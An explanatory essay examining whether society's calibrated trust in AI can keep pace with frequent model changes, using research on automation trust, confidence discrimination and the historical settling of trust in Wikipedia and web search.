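# Can society's trust in AI keep up with changes in what AI can do?

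## What calibrated trust is and what keeping pace would require

Calibrated trust in something matches how reliable it is. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea for machines that share control with a human operator, such as autopilots and factory controllers, and researchers now apply it to AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies alter or replace the model behind a chatbot every few months, and each of these releases, announced or not, can change how often its answers are right. People took years to learn roughly how far to rely on Wikipedia and web search. Whether they can learn the same about AI depends on how quickly they adjust their beliefs about a system when it changes.

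### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) begins with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. With AI advice, the equivalent failures are overreliance, or accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance, or rejecting or ignoring outputs that would have helped.

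Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. For a system that answers questions, the most important part of that attitude is a belief about how reliable the system is, and we can compare trust in this narrow sense with the system's measured reliability. Reliance is acting on the output, whether or not one believes it. People often rely on a system more or less than they trust it. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it but use it anyway because she is too unsure of her own skill to work without it. A student with a deadline may hand in an answer she only half believes.

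Experiments tend not to distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in much the same way, often by counting how many times users follow an AI's prediction. This count is good evidence about reliance, but it is evidence about trust only if hurry, laziness and self-doubt had little effect on users' choices.

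### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best, and reliability is how often its output is correct on a given kind of task. Suppose a system succeeds at some task on 80% of attempts, each independent of the others. A demonstration that shows the best of five attempts will show a success more than 99.9% of the time, but a business that needs all five attempts to succeed will get that only 33% of the time.

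Capability can also grow much faster than reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. The newer models were substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability score rose only a little, with a moderate gain on a simulated customer-service job and almost none on a test of general assistance. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

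That score combines consistency between runs, resistance to rewording and faults, and the match between an agent's confidence and its success. It deliberately leaves out accuracy. Newer models were right more often, but the properties that make a system easy to learn about lagged behind. Last week's success is little guide for a user if the same request may fail today. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone.

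### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Ann thinks each answer has a 90% chance of being right but can't tell which ten are wrong. Ben also expects 90 right answers, but he can pick out the ten wrong ones. Both are calibrated, but only Ben has discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones case by case. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about a model's confidence in its own answers. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has no discriminative power.

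This difference affects how many errors Ann and Ben catch. If Ann accepts everything, she accepts ten errors. If she has time to check ten answers, she has to choose them at random and will catch one error on average. Ben also checks ten answers, but he catches all ten errors.

Relying on the AI the right amount would not be enough for Ann either. If she accepts 90 answers at random, about nine of them will be wrong, and about nine of the ten she rejects will be right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates two sources of loss. It compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who relies on the AI equally often but knows, for each case, whether the AI or the human is more likely to be right. Discrimination loss is how much worse the person does than this ideal decision-maker. Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker still loses by relying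 on the AI too much or too little overall.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person has more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1, so Ann scores 0.5 and Ben 1. Real users have been much closer to Ann. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, whereas the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were, and longer explanations raised their confidence without improving their discrimination.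 The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are now several generations old, and most participants were not experts in the questions, so the exact figures are out of date. The result of a simulation based on a second experiment may have aged better. Matching the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence improved both people's calibration and their discrimination, which suggests that people had judged the answers poorly partly because of what the systems showed them.

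When confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, avoiding errors means discarding many right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with a 25% error rate and an AUC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring errors down to 5%. With an AUC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. A person who discards answers she doubts faces the same kind of tradeoff, and presumably a worse one at an AUC of 0.6.

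Knowing a system's reliability on each kind of task is a useful middle level between one overall percentage and Ben's perfect knowledge. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions were about geography and the system got 79 right, while 20 asked for legal citations and it got 11 right. The total is still 90. A lawyer who applies the overall figure to citations expects two bad ones in twenty and gets nine. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that attaches to a particular function, and people can achieve it. In the industrial simulations Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A chatbot makes this harder because every task goes through the same text box. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, argues that users need to recognise situations of high and low reliability and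 adapt to them, and that shifting their average level of trust is not enough.

### What an average hides

Calibration on average is just as weak a guarantee for a society as for a single user. If a system is right 90% of the time, but half the population believes it is right 99% of the time and the other half believes 81%, the average belief is correct even though nobody holds it. The resulting mistakes do not cancel out, because the first half lets errors through and the second half discards good answers.

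*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports both mistakes in a small community of trivia players. In a tournament, 23 experienced players in nine teams chose AI teammates and could mute any that kept answering wrongly. Compared with a perfect policy based on full knowledge of the questions, which no real team could have followed, 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% came too early, the early ones by almost half a round on average. Muting helped eight teams, but the ninth, a strong one, muted too much. These players were experts who saw the AI fail firsthand, so ordinary users probably vary at least as much.

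People also start from different evidence. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 6% of respondents said they had come across inaccurate information from chatbots very often in the previous 30 days, 13% quite often, 34% sometimes and 27% rarely. These differences must come partly from the tasks people bring and partly from how many errors they notice, but the two cannot be separated using the survey answers. In a representative US survey from May 2025, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. A person can believe that of a system that is right half the time or one that is right 99% of the time, so this broad agreement is little guide to how accurate people think AI is.

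Who holds which wrong belief also matters. If hobbyists trust a system too little on recipes and pharmacists trust it too much on doses, average trust may look well calibrated, but the harm will still be serious.

### Settling on a truth and following one

If a system's reliability never changed, every checked answer, meaning one the user later learns was right or wrong, would add to the same body of evidence. The user's estimate of reliability would then settle as its errors shrank, a process called convergence. But if a release moves reliability on some task from 90% to 97%, or down to 70%, the old evidence describes a system that no longer exists. A long record can then do more damage than a short one, because it takes more new evidence to outweigh. Updating the estimate as reliability changes is called tracking, and the gap between present reliability and a belief formed on earlier evidence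 is called the lag.

Two decades ago, Lee and See criticised studies of calibration that looked only at accumulated experience and ignored continuous recalibration. They used the term "temporal specificity" for trust that follows changes in a system over time. In simulated process plants, most of the drop in trust came immediately after a fault and the rest came gradually, along an exponential curve whose time constant shows how quickly trust adjusts. A model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

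Trust did not fully recover when reliability improved, perhaps because operators who had switched to manual control no longer saw the automation at work. When the automation was unreliable early on, trust and reliance also stayed lower even after it improved. If the same holds for AI, people who gave up on a chatbot after an early disappointment may underrate its successors for a long time.

Plant operators, however, had a large advantage over chatbot users because they could see what the machinery did. People cannot track a change they see no evidence of. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that when people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an always-accurate assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate assistant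 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

Some lag is unavoidable, because people can only gain experience with a release after it comes out. The sensible test is whether the lag does little harm before the next change. That harm grows with the gap between what people believe and what the system can do, the number of decisions they base on the outdated belief, and the severity of each mistake. A belief about recipe suggestions can be a year out of date without hurting anyone, but one about drug doses may be dangerous after a week. The interval between releases matters as much as the speed of learning, because even people who learn quickly can fall behind a system that changes constantly.

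### Do societies adjust?

*Can We Trust A.I. To Tell the Truth?*, an essay in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, clearly states the optimistic view. It mainly argues against censoring disinformation, and its central premise is that humanity has generally managed earlier changes in how people get information. Writing, printing, newspapers, encyclopedias, television and search engines were each without precedent, and people handled them through "the key trick of calibration". They estimate how accurate different sources are on different topics, and revise the estimates. They let sources criticise one another, and they compare what a source claimed with what later turned out to be true. They overestimate some sources and underestimate others, but can get it right on average if they want to. The essay concludes that, with time and experience, the same should work for generative AI.

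The list of precedents is impressive, but the essay doesn't measure how long any adjustment took or what losses came with it. Being right on average is also the weaker achievement, as Ann and the pharmacists illustrate. And a track record predicts future reliability only while the source stays roughly the same. A printed encyclopedia doesn't change, and a newspaper usually takes years to do so.

Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, are less confident. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* accepts that people and institutions adapt to new information technology. When things get worse, people lose trust and invent new ways of assessing truth. But this adaptation happens "at human speed", while AI will change the environment faster and faster. Some processes also reinforce themselves. The better people's reasoning tools are, the more easily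 they recognise better ones. Models train on text that earlier models wrote, so inaccuracies can carry over. Early systems shape what users expect and therefore what sells, and an imperfect system that arrives first may keep its users because they already trust it. Forethought argues that such loops could push a society to an extreme before correction has time to work.

This argument doesn't supply measured speeds either. Its historical examples, the Scientific Revolution and cults, show that self-reinforcement occurs but not how common it is. Forethought says the loops could make matters much better or much worse, and that beliefs can drift only so far because people are not infinitely suggestible and often run into facts that contradict what they believe.

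Both sides expect people to adjust, but they disagree about whether people will adjust fast enough, and whether bad information can damage the judgement they would need to correct it. *Project ideas*, an earlier essay by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, warns that if the information landscape gets bad enough, it "might not be self-correcting", because people may no longer have the judgement to switch to something better.

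Finnveden treats appropriate trust as something a society has to build. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he sets out norms, practices and institutions that would let people trust AI-produced findings when those findings deserve it, including openness about how an AI reached its result and independent evaluators of truthfulness. He thinks timing matters because people are readier to support a new method of finding the truth while they still expect it to confirm their views, and may turn against it once they learn that it will not.

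The proposal is relevant to a problem the Reason essay raises for its own argument. The essay says people care less about associating with accurate sources than with prestigious ones and those of their own tribe. If so, good evidence about a new release could change few people's beliefs because its source lacks prestige or belongs to another tribe. Finnveden would have many institutions with different political affiliations verify the same AI methods, so that as many people as possible hear the result from someone they already trust.

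## How trust in Wikipedia settled

The *Reason* essay lists information sources that people learned to judge but doesn't give dates for when they learned. Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that anyone can edit, is recent enough that we can try to date the change. It opened in January 2001, and people argued for years about whether to trust it.

### Seventeen years of press coverage

*From Anarchy to Wikiality, Glaring Bias to Good Cop* (Benjakob and Harrison, 2020) divides press coverage of the English Wikipedia into four periods. Until 2004 or 2005, journalists treated the site as a curiosity and repeatedly compared it with Encyclopædia Britannica. From 2005 to 2008, they worried about its effect on truth and expertise. From 2011 to 2017, they wrote mostly about bias, prompted at first by a survey in which fewer than 13% of the contributors who responded were women. Since 2018, they have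 mostly praised it as the "good cop" of the internet.

The most important change came in 2011, when reporters began asking why so few women write Wikipedia. Reporters who ask this have usually stopped questioning whether it is a real encyclopedia, and Benjakob and Harrison suggest that the new subject implied acceptance. If so, the press accepted Wikipedia after about ten years and came to admire it after seventeen.

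Wikipedia gained trust only partly because of its accuracy. Benjakob and Harrison credit the warm coverage after 2018 largely to Donald Trump's presidency and the coronavirus pandemic, and they note that journalists were turning against commercial platforms such as Facebook at the same time. They write that Wikipedia had improved but kept the same model, while the internet around it had changed. A source can gain trust because its rivals have become worse, which is a good reason to use it more but isn't evidence that it makes fewer mistakes.

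Readers came to rely on Wikipedia while newspapers were still asking whether it was destroying expertise. *Wikipedia in the eyes of its beholders* (Okoli, Mehdi and colleagues, 2014) reviews 99 studies of Wikipedia's readers, including one that followed the web use of Australian biomedical students on campus. Wikipedia featured in 2% of their sessions in 2005 and in 16% by 2008.

It is harder to tell when trust itself settled, because each survey covers only one moment and can't show whether trust was rising, falling or already stable. In 2014 the polling company YouGov found that about two thirds of British people trusted Wikipedia's authors to tell the truth, a much higher share than trusted journalists. The question was about honesty, so the result doesn't show whether people thought the pages were accurate.

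### The hoax and the comparison

The public got opposite lessons about Wikipedia from two events in late 2005. On 29 November the journalist John Seigenthaler wrote in *USA Today* about a false Wikipedia biography of him. Its anonymous author suggested that Seigenthaler, a former assistant to Robert Kennedy, might have been involved in Kennedy's assassination. Sixteen days later the science journal *Nature* published the first comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica to use expert reviewers.

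Nature sent experts pairs of entries on 50 scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from Britannica, without telling them which was which, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements, 162 in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three). Wikipedia's entry on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev had the most errors, 19, compared with 8 in Britannica's.

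Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that Nature retract its comparison of Wikipedia with Britannica. It pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies than Britannica, although Nature's headline said it came "close". It also complained that some reviewers had seen only fragments. One judged a 6,000-word article on lipids by its 350-word introduction, and another received combined passages from two articles. Nature's staff had not checked the reviewers' claims, dozens of which Britannica disputed. Nature (2006) rejected the accusations and stood by the comparison as fair.

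Britannica's complaint about fragments is strong, because a reviewer who sees only an introduction will report omissions that the full article doesn't have. The real gap may well have been wider than 162 to 123. The complaint about unchecked claims is harder to weigh, because the same experts also judged Wikipedia's entries, and Britannica had no reason to look for mistaken criticisms of those.

The dispute made little difference to what people remembered. More than 112 news outlets carried the Associated Press report of Nature's finding. Britannica emailed its rebuttal to 5,000 customers and planned newspaper advertisements, according to The Signpost's *Britannica responds to Nature* (2006). Fifteen years later, Benjakob and Harrison still summarise the result by calling Wikipedia "as accurate as" Britannica, although the figures were less favourable to Wikipedia.

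Neither event could show a reader how far to rely on Wikipedia for what she wanted to know. The hoax involved a single biography, and Nature tested only science articles. Someone looking up one fact also needs to know what share of Wikipedia's statements are right, and a count of errors per article doesn't show that.

### A slowly improving target

Wikipedia was changing while people decided whether to trust it. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, Steinsson (2023) rated the opening sections of 63 English articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. He read a stable version of each from the end of every year up to 2020 and rated it on a five-step scale, from text that treated a fringe view as normal to text that stated as fact that the view was wrong. Early versions of the homeopathy article reported what advocates and critics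 said, but by 2020 the first line called homeopathy pseudoscience.

Overall, articles moved towards rejecting fringe views, and none moved the other way. Steinsson attributes this mainly to the departure of editors who favoured fringe content. They lost early disputes, and many then quit or were banned for breaking the rules. The editors who stayed could tighten the standards for sources with less and less opposition. He found no single turning point, and the change took most of two decades.

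His sample covers only contested subjects, so it can't show whether Wikipedia also became more accurate on dates or chemical formulas. Some people would also dispute that the change was an improvement. Larry Sanger, the co-founder who wrote the original neutrality rule, meant it to include a broad range of views and has condemned how editors came to interpret it. But the later articles were more reliable for a reader who wants to know what the evidence supports on vaccines or the climate.

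Public opinion was therefore tracking accuracy that changed slowly and, on these subjects, improved. Suppose that accuracy on some topic rose steadily from 90% to 95% over ten years. A belief three years out of date would be too low by only about 1.5 percentage points, and the person holding it would check a little more than necessary. A new release of an AI model can change its reliability by more than that in a day, and the change can be for the worse.

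Some of Wikipedia's properties have hardly changed. Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25* describes a 2008 test in which the philosopher P. D. Magnus planted 36 factual errors in articles about famous philosophers. Editors removed more than a third within 48 hours. He repeated the test in 2023 and got the same ratio. Anyone who learned from the first test that many plausible errors survive for at least two days would still have been right in 2023.

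However, lessons about one edition don't always apply to another. The Croatian Wikipedia has the same core rules as the English one, but Steinsson notes that it has lent credence to pseudohistory. Further improvement isn't guaranteed either. Human page views were about 8% lower in some months of 2025 than a year earlier, and Wikipedia's supporters partly blame AI summaries in search results. They fear that fewer visitors will mean fewer editors and slower corrections. If they are right, people who keep trusting Wikipedia out of habit will begin to trust it too much.

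### What French students learned, and from whom

In 2012, Mothe and Sahut surveyed 841 French pupils and students aged 11 to 25 for *How trust in Wikipedia evolves*. The youngest group, aged 11 to 15, trusted Wikipedia more for schoolwork than for leisure, while Master's students trusted it much more for leisure than for academic work. On the face of it, the Master's students had learned to trust Wikipedia for some tasks and not for others, as calibration requires.

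Mothe and Sahut conclude that this distrust came largely from what other people said. The respondents' own experience doesn't seem to have caused it, since 92.7% said that the information they found on Wikipedia was mostly accurate, and this figure did not differ significantly between levels of education. But only 31.7% of the youngest group thought their teachers had a poor opinion of Wikipedia, compared with 76.7% of master's students. More than half of all respondents had heard a teacher criticise it, while the opinions they heard from friends were more favourable.

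Some of this caution came from concern about marks. Among students old enough to write bibliographies, half refused to cite Wikipedia, 18% always cited it when they used it, and the rest said it depended on the teacher. University students used Wikipedia more than schoolchildren did, yet master's students were the most reluctant to cite it. The survey shows that greater reliance on Wikipedia can go with less public approval of it. It doesn't prove that the same person grows warier with each year of study, because it compared different people at different stages, and only about 15% of the university students invited took part.

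The 92.7% figure is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. In their open comments, only one of the 841 respondents mentioned finding mistakes in Wikipedia, while Nature's experts had found about four in an average science article. The two groups read different articles in different languages, and the students were describing Wikipedia in general, not listing its errors. Even so, most of the students had probably read errors without noticing them. They can't have checked many of the answers that gave them their good opinion, and a reader who never discovers an error will think well of any clearly written source.

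A source's reputation can also make readers worse at judging its text. Mothe and Sahut describe an experiment in which Flanagin and Metzger showed readers the same information under the names of different encyclopedias. People found it more credible under Britannica's name than under Wikipedia's. Adults paid more attention to the content and judged Wikipedia's articles to be as credible as Britannica's, but teenagers were more sceptical. According to Okoli and colleagues, young readers preferred the text written by ordinary users, provided they didn't know who had written it.

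### What made learning possible

Wikipedia still gave its readers unusually good material to learn from, because articles cite their sources and anyone can open a record of every edit. Jake Orlowitz, who founded a library service for Wikipedia's editors, draws on the writer Clay Shirky in an essay in *Wikipedia @ 20* (Reagle and Koerner, 2020). Shirky observed that Britannica asked people to trust an institution, whereas Wikipedia suggests that "you can vest authority in a visible process". People who can see how the process works, and that the results are acceptable, may come to trust it over time.

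Kittur, Suh and Chi, in *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?*, tested whether seeing an article's editing history changes how much people trust it. They chose eight articles, half of which had passed a quality review, and added a panel about each article's history. One version of the panel showed that the text had recently been stable and that an established editor had made the last change. The other showed recent upheaval and an anonymous last edit. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the article belonged in a collection of trustworthy articles. Although each article's text stayed the same, the reassuring panel raised ratings above those for articles with no panel, and the worrying one lowered them.

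The experiment shows that readers respond to an article's history, but also that they can easily be misled. The researchers had manipulated the panels to look good or bad, and readers followed them whether the article was strong or weak. Readers also had to answer questions about the panel before rating the article, which made the panel hard to ignore. Ordinary readers have to open the history and work out what it means. An accurate summary on the page might help them judge how much to trust an article, but a misleading one would just as easily make their judgment worse.

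Among the articles shown with a panel, participants rated those that had passed review above the others, so they had some ability of their own to tell better articles from worse ones. The experiment didn't test whether they could find a wrong sentence within an article.

It also helped that everyone who opens an English article at a given moment reads the same text. Seigenthaler exposed a false biography of himself that any reader could have opened, and Nature's experts could test the same entries the public read. Corrections also reach every reader. In 2004, the ecologist Ian Ramjohn found that Wikipedia's account of the government of Trinidad and Tobago was ten years out of date, and he fixed it within minutes. According to Scientific American, AI-generated summaries have no public edit history, and users can't correct them as they can a sentence on Wikipedia.

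### Start there, but do not cite it

In early 2007, the history department at Middlebury College in the United States adopted a policy on Wikipedia after several students repeated errors from the site about Japanese history. The department called Wikipedia "extraordinarily convenient" but inevitably prone to inaccuracies, and it held students responsible for any errors they copied. Neil Waters, who taught those students, told students that Wikipedia was a fine place to look for a topic or begin their research, although the press described the department as at war with the site.

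Many students adopted a similar habit. Okoli and colleagues describe a study of journalism and communication students who knew about Wikipedia's weaknesses but didn't verify its articles and instead followed the links to other sources. Other students used Wikipedia for background early in a project and turned to scholarly sources later.

"Start there, but do not cite it" works well as advice because people can follow it without knowing whether Wikipedia is right 90% or 97% of the time, and it stays useful as that figure changes. It sends readers to sources they can check, so they may catch a mistake in the article before it reaches their essays. But it covers only research that continues past the first lookup, and someone who looks up a fact on her phone usually stops at Wikipedia.

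Robert Cummings, who teaches with Wikipedia at an American university, recalls in Reagle and Koerner's collection that many teachers barred it from their classrooms because unqualified, anonymous editors wrote it. He adds that many of the same teachers used it in their offices. A survey of 105 university teachers, published in 2010, supports his account. About a fifth found Wikipedia not credible at all, more than half found it moderately or very credible, and 85 used it at least occasionally for teaching or research.

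The bans may have outlived their reasons. Teachers had a good objection that better accuracy could never remove, because an encyclopedia summarises other people's work and university students are supposed to read that work themselves. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales agreed that it was not an acceptable source for student papers. But if that had been the main concern, students would have learned to distrust printed encyclopedias just as much. In 2012, the French students aged about 16 and over trusted printed encyclopedias more than Wikipedia for academic work, and the difference was especially large among master's students. They had become suspicious of Wikipedia in particular, even though Nature had found only a modest difference in science entries seven years earlier.

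Advice also changes slowly because teachers repeat it without the evidence behind it. Diana Park, a science librarian who has taught a university course on Wikipedia, told Scientific American that there was "always a lot of 'Don't use Wikipedia'". She said she enjoys seeing students take charge of something they have long heard is wrong. Some teachers have softened their position and others now assign Wikipedia editing as coursework, but Cummings describes the change overall as gradual and begrudging.

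### Was the result calibration?

The favourable evidence comes from judgements of particular qualities. In a 2011 study that Okoli and colleagues review, student readers rated a sample of Wikipedia articles as accurate and objective but only moderately complete. That same year, a group of mostly doctors who edit Wikipedia's medical pages reviewed the research on its health articles and concluded that they contained few errors but were often incomplete. The two groups assessed different articles, and the doctors had a stake in Wikipedia, so the match is suggestive at best. Still, the students seem to have had a fair idea of which faults to expect.

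General caution about Wikipedia did not keep future doctors from relying on it, which is more worrying because mistakes in medicine can do serious harm. Among 186 medical students who had recently finished their psychiatric training, 47% had used Wikipedia as one of their main sources to prepare for psychiatry exams. Most of them also used books of practice questions, which would have caught some errors. Another team checked Wikipedia's drug information for pharmacy students, found every article it examined incomplete or inaccurate, and advised against using the site.

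Okoli and colleagues suspect that surveys exaggerate readers' caution about Wikipedia. Survey respondents stress that some of its content may be false, but its enormous readership suggests that in practice they believe most of what they read there. Trust measured by surveys may therefore look better calibrated than people's actual reliance on Wikipedia.

Most people also formed their opinion of Wikipedia without understanding how it works. Orlowitz writes that many know anyone can edit it, but far fewer know that an edit then has to get past automatic filters and human patrols. Park makes a similar point about its peer review. Benjakob and Harrison found that the public still understood its processes poorly after two decades. A survey of students in Okoli and colleagues' review found that frequent readers knew more than others, so using the site did teach some people how it worked. But a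 reader who knows only that anyone can edit will expect vandalism, which editors repair faster than any other fault, typically within minutes according to research cited by Kittur and colleagues. Errors that look like ordinary facts last longer and are harder for readers to spot. Most of the ones Magnus planted were still there two days later.

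## How trust in web search settled

A search engine is harder to judge than an encyclopedia. Wikipedia works in the open, whereas Google keeps most of its ranking method private. A person who relies on search also has to trust both that the engine has put good pages near the top and that those pages are right. Still, most people online were searching confidently by 2004, and American surveys found that their opinion of search engines had barely changed eight years later. Trust seems to have settled early and remained stable, but this is weak evidence that people had learned how reliable search was.

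### Eight years without movement

In mid-2004 the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a US research group, surveyed 2,200 adults by telephone, 1,399 of whom used the internet. *Search Engine Users* (Fallows, 2005) reported that 68% of searchers called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information, while 19% disagreed. *Search Engine Use 2012* (Pew Research Center, 2012) reported that 66% called them fair and unbiased in February 2012. The first survey's margin of error for internet users was three points, so the two-point drop is not evidence of change.

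In 2004, 47% of searchers mainly used Google and 26% mainly used Yahoo, but by 2012 Google had 83% and Yahoo 6%. Many people must therefore have been giving the same judgment of a different company's product. In 2012, 52% of searchers also said results had become more relevant and useful over time, and 7% said the opposite.

The figure may have stayed flat because the fairness of search engines hadn't changed. An engine can become much better at finding relevant pages without becoming more or less biased. If that happened, people were right to keep giving the same answer.

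Another possible explanation is that opposite changes cancelled out. In 2004, 65% of people with at least six years online called search engines fair, compared with 73% of people with less experience. If experience makes people more sceptical, the overall figure should have fallen by 2012 as users gained experience, unless something else pushed it up. The figure did fall among the oldest searchers, from 66% to 54%, but was 72% in both surveys among those under 30. These groups are small, so part of the fall could be due to chance.

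People may also have kept their opinion because ordinary searching gave them no reason to change it. Someone who finds a page that answers her question never sees the pages the engine ranked too low, so she can search every day for years without learning anything about bias. I find this the most plausible explanation because searchers in 2004 had missed much more obvious facts about their results.

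The two Pew surveys can't show that trust in search was calibrated, because Pew asked people whether search engines were fair but didn't test whether they were. The surveys also can't rule out a fall and recovery in trust during the eight years between them.

### Confident but unaware

By 2004, search engines were mixing paid results with unpaid ones. Only 38% of the searchers in Fallows's report knew this, and 18% said they could always tell which results were paid. Awareness was no higher than two and a half years earlier. Yet 92% felt confident in their search skills, and 45% said they would stop using an engine that wasn't clear about its paid results.

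Carelessness doesn't fully explain this. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had already told search companies to disclose payments more clearly. But nearly all the professional librarians who tested 15 search engines for the consumer group WebWatch still had trouble with some of the labels or explanations.

Searchers who knew about paid results trusted search less. Fallows found that 55% of searchers who did not consider search engines fair had heard of paid results, compared with 33% of those who considered them fair. Learning about the payments may have made people more sceptical, but people who were already sceptical may also have been more likely to read about them.

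### Secretly changing the order

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tested how far students would follow Google's ranking when it was wrong. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007), 22 Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions, some of which required finding a particular website and others a fact. One group saw Google's normal results. For a second group, the researchers swapped the first two results, and for a third they reversed the order of the first ten. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked.

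The students strongly favoured links near the top of the page, even when the descriptions under them were less relevant. When the researchers made the ranking worse, the students examined the results more carefully but succeeded less often.

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives click counts from what appears to be the same experiment. Other people had judged how relevant each link's description looked. In the group that saw the first two results swapped, these judges preferred the second link on 36 results pages. Students clicked only the first link on 10 of those pages and only the second on 7. On the 28 pages where the judges preferred the first link, students clicked only the first on 15 and only the second on 1. Relevance did affect students' choices, but even when the second link looked more relevant, they chose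 the first about as often.

Following the ranking is usually sensible. If the first result is normally the best, a student who clicks it saves the time of comparing descriptions. The experiment broke a pattern that the students had learned from real use, and ten questions may have been too few for them to unlearn it.

None of the students had suspected any manipulation when the researchers asked afterwards, and this matters more for a system that changes without warning. Those with reversed results read further down the page and clicked lower links, so they reacted to the poor results without working out that the ranking was the cause. However, the team had usable eye recordings from only 16 students, five or six in each group.

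### The replication

A later replication only partly confirmed the experiment's best-known finding. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) used the same three arrangements and similar tasks with 25 participants at a German university. Position again influenced where participants looked, but this time relevance affected which results they clicked far more than position did. When the researchers reversed the list, about half of the first clicks went to the last result, which Google had originally ranked first.

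The experiment had only 25 participants, about eight for each arrangement, and they were unusual searchers. Most studied library and information management or a related subject, and their courses may have taught them to search the web well. The researchers suggest this as one explanation and a general improvement in people's searching over ten years as another, but their experiment can't separate the two.

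The researchers also measured relevance differently in the replication. Outsiders had judged the descriptions in the original experiment, but this time the participants rated the results themselves after finishing each task. The researchers consider this an improvement because relevance depends on the person searching. But a participant who has just opened a page and found the answer there will probably rate it as relevant, which would make her click look better informed than it was.

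Still, the participants coped with a bad ranking. It mainly slowed them down, as they spent about 38 seconds on a reversed results page, compared with 17 seconds on a normal one. This shows that some people could judge results for themselves when the first few links were poor, but I would not conclude that the public had learned to do so.

### Who can spot an ad?

Pew had only asked people whether they could recognise paid results, but larger German studies tested whether they could. In *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2017), Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues showed screenshots of Google results to a representative sample of 1,000 internet users. Few could reliably tell the ads from the organic results.

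Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) note in *Misplaced trust* that about 91% of the people in that study had rated their own research skills in the top two of six grades. Their own survey, in early 2020, covered 2,012 German internet users. Before the test, they explained to participants that website owners can pay Google for a prominent place. One test page, with results for "tax return help", had two ads above the organic results and two below. Of the people who saw it on a large screen, 19.7% said it had no ads. Ordinary users, who get no such explanation just before they search, would presumably do worse.

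People who trusted Google more were somewhat worse at sorting the results, but the correlations were small (0.2 or less) and excluded everyone who said a page had no results of the kind in question. Knowledge and trust are therefore only weakly linked, and the survey can't show that teaching people about ads would lower their trust.

About a third of respondents to the German survey agreed that Google was fair and unbiased, roughly half of Pew's figure. Unlike Pew's survey, the German one offered a neutral answer, which 38% chose, and asked people in another country about only one company, so the lower figure doesn't mean trust had collapsed.

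Mistaking an ad for an organic result often does little harm. In *How users' knowledge of advertisements influences their viewing and selection behavior*, Schultheiß and Lewandowski gave 100 people search tasks on a computer and a phone, tracked their eye movements, and then tested their knowledge of search advertising. People who knew less clicked on ads more often and looked less at the organic results. But when the task was to find information, about 3% of searches on the computer ended in a click on an ad. The figure rose to 25% when the task was to reach a particular website, such as Apple's. Someone who mistakes Apple's ad for an organic result still reaches the right site, though Apple pays for the click.

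The risk is greater for someone choosing a product or a tax adviser, because advertisers' place on the page depends partly on how much they pay. Google has repeatedly redesigned its ad labels and, according to Schultheiß and Lewandowski, has tended to make them subtler.

### A habit that works

People mostly learned a routine for searching. They type a few words, open a result near the top and try again if it doesn't help. They can do this well without knowing how Google orders its results or even how it makes money. In a representative German survey that Schultheiß and Lewandowski cite, 40% of people named a wrong source of income for Google or said they didn't know.

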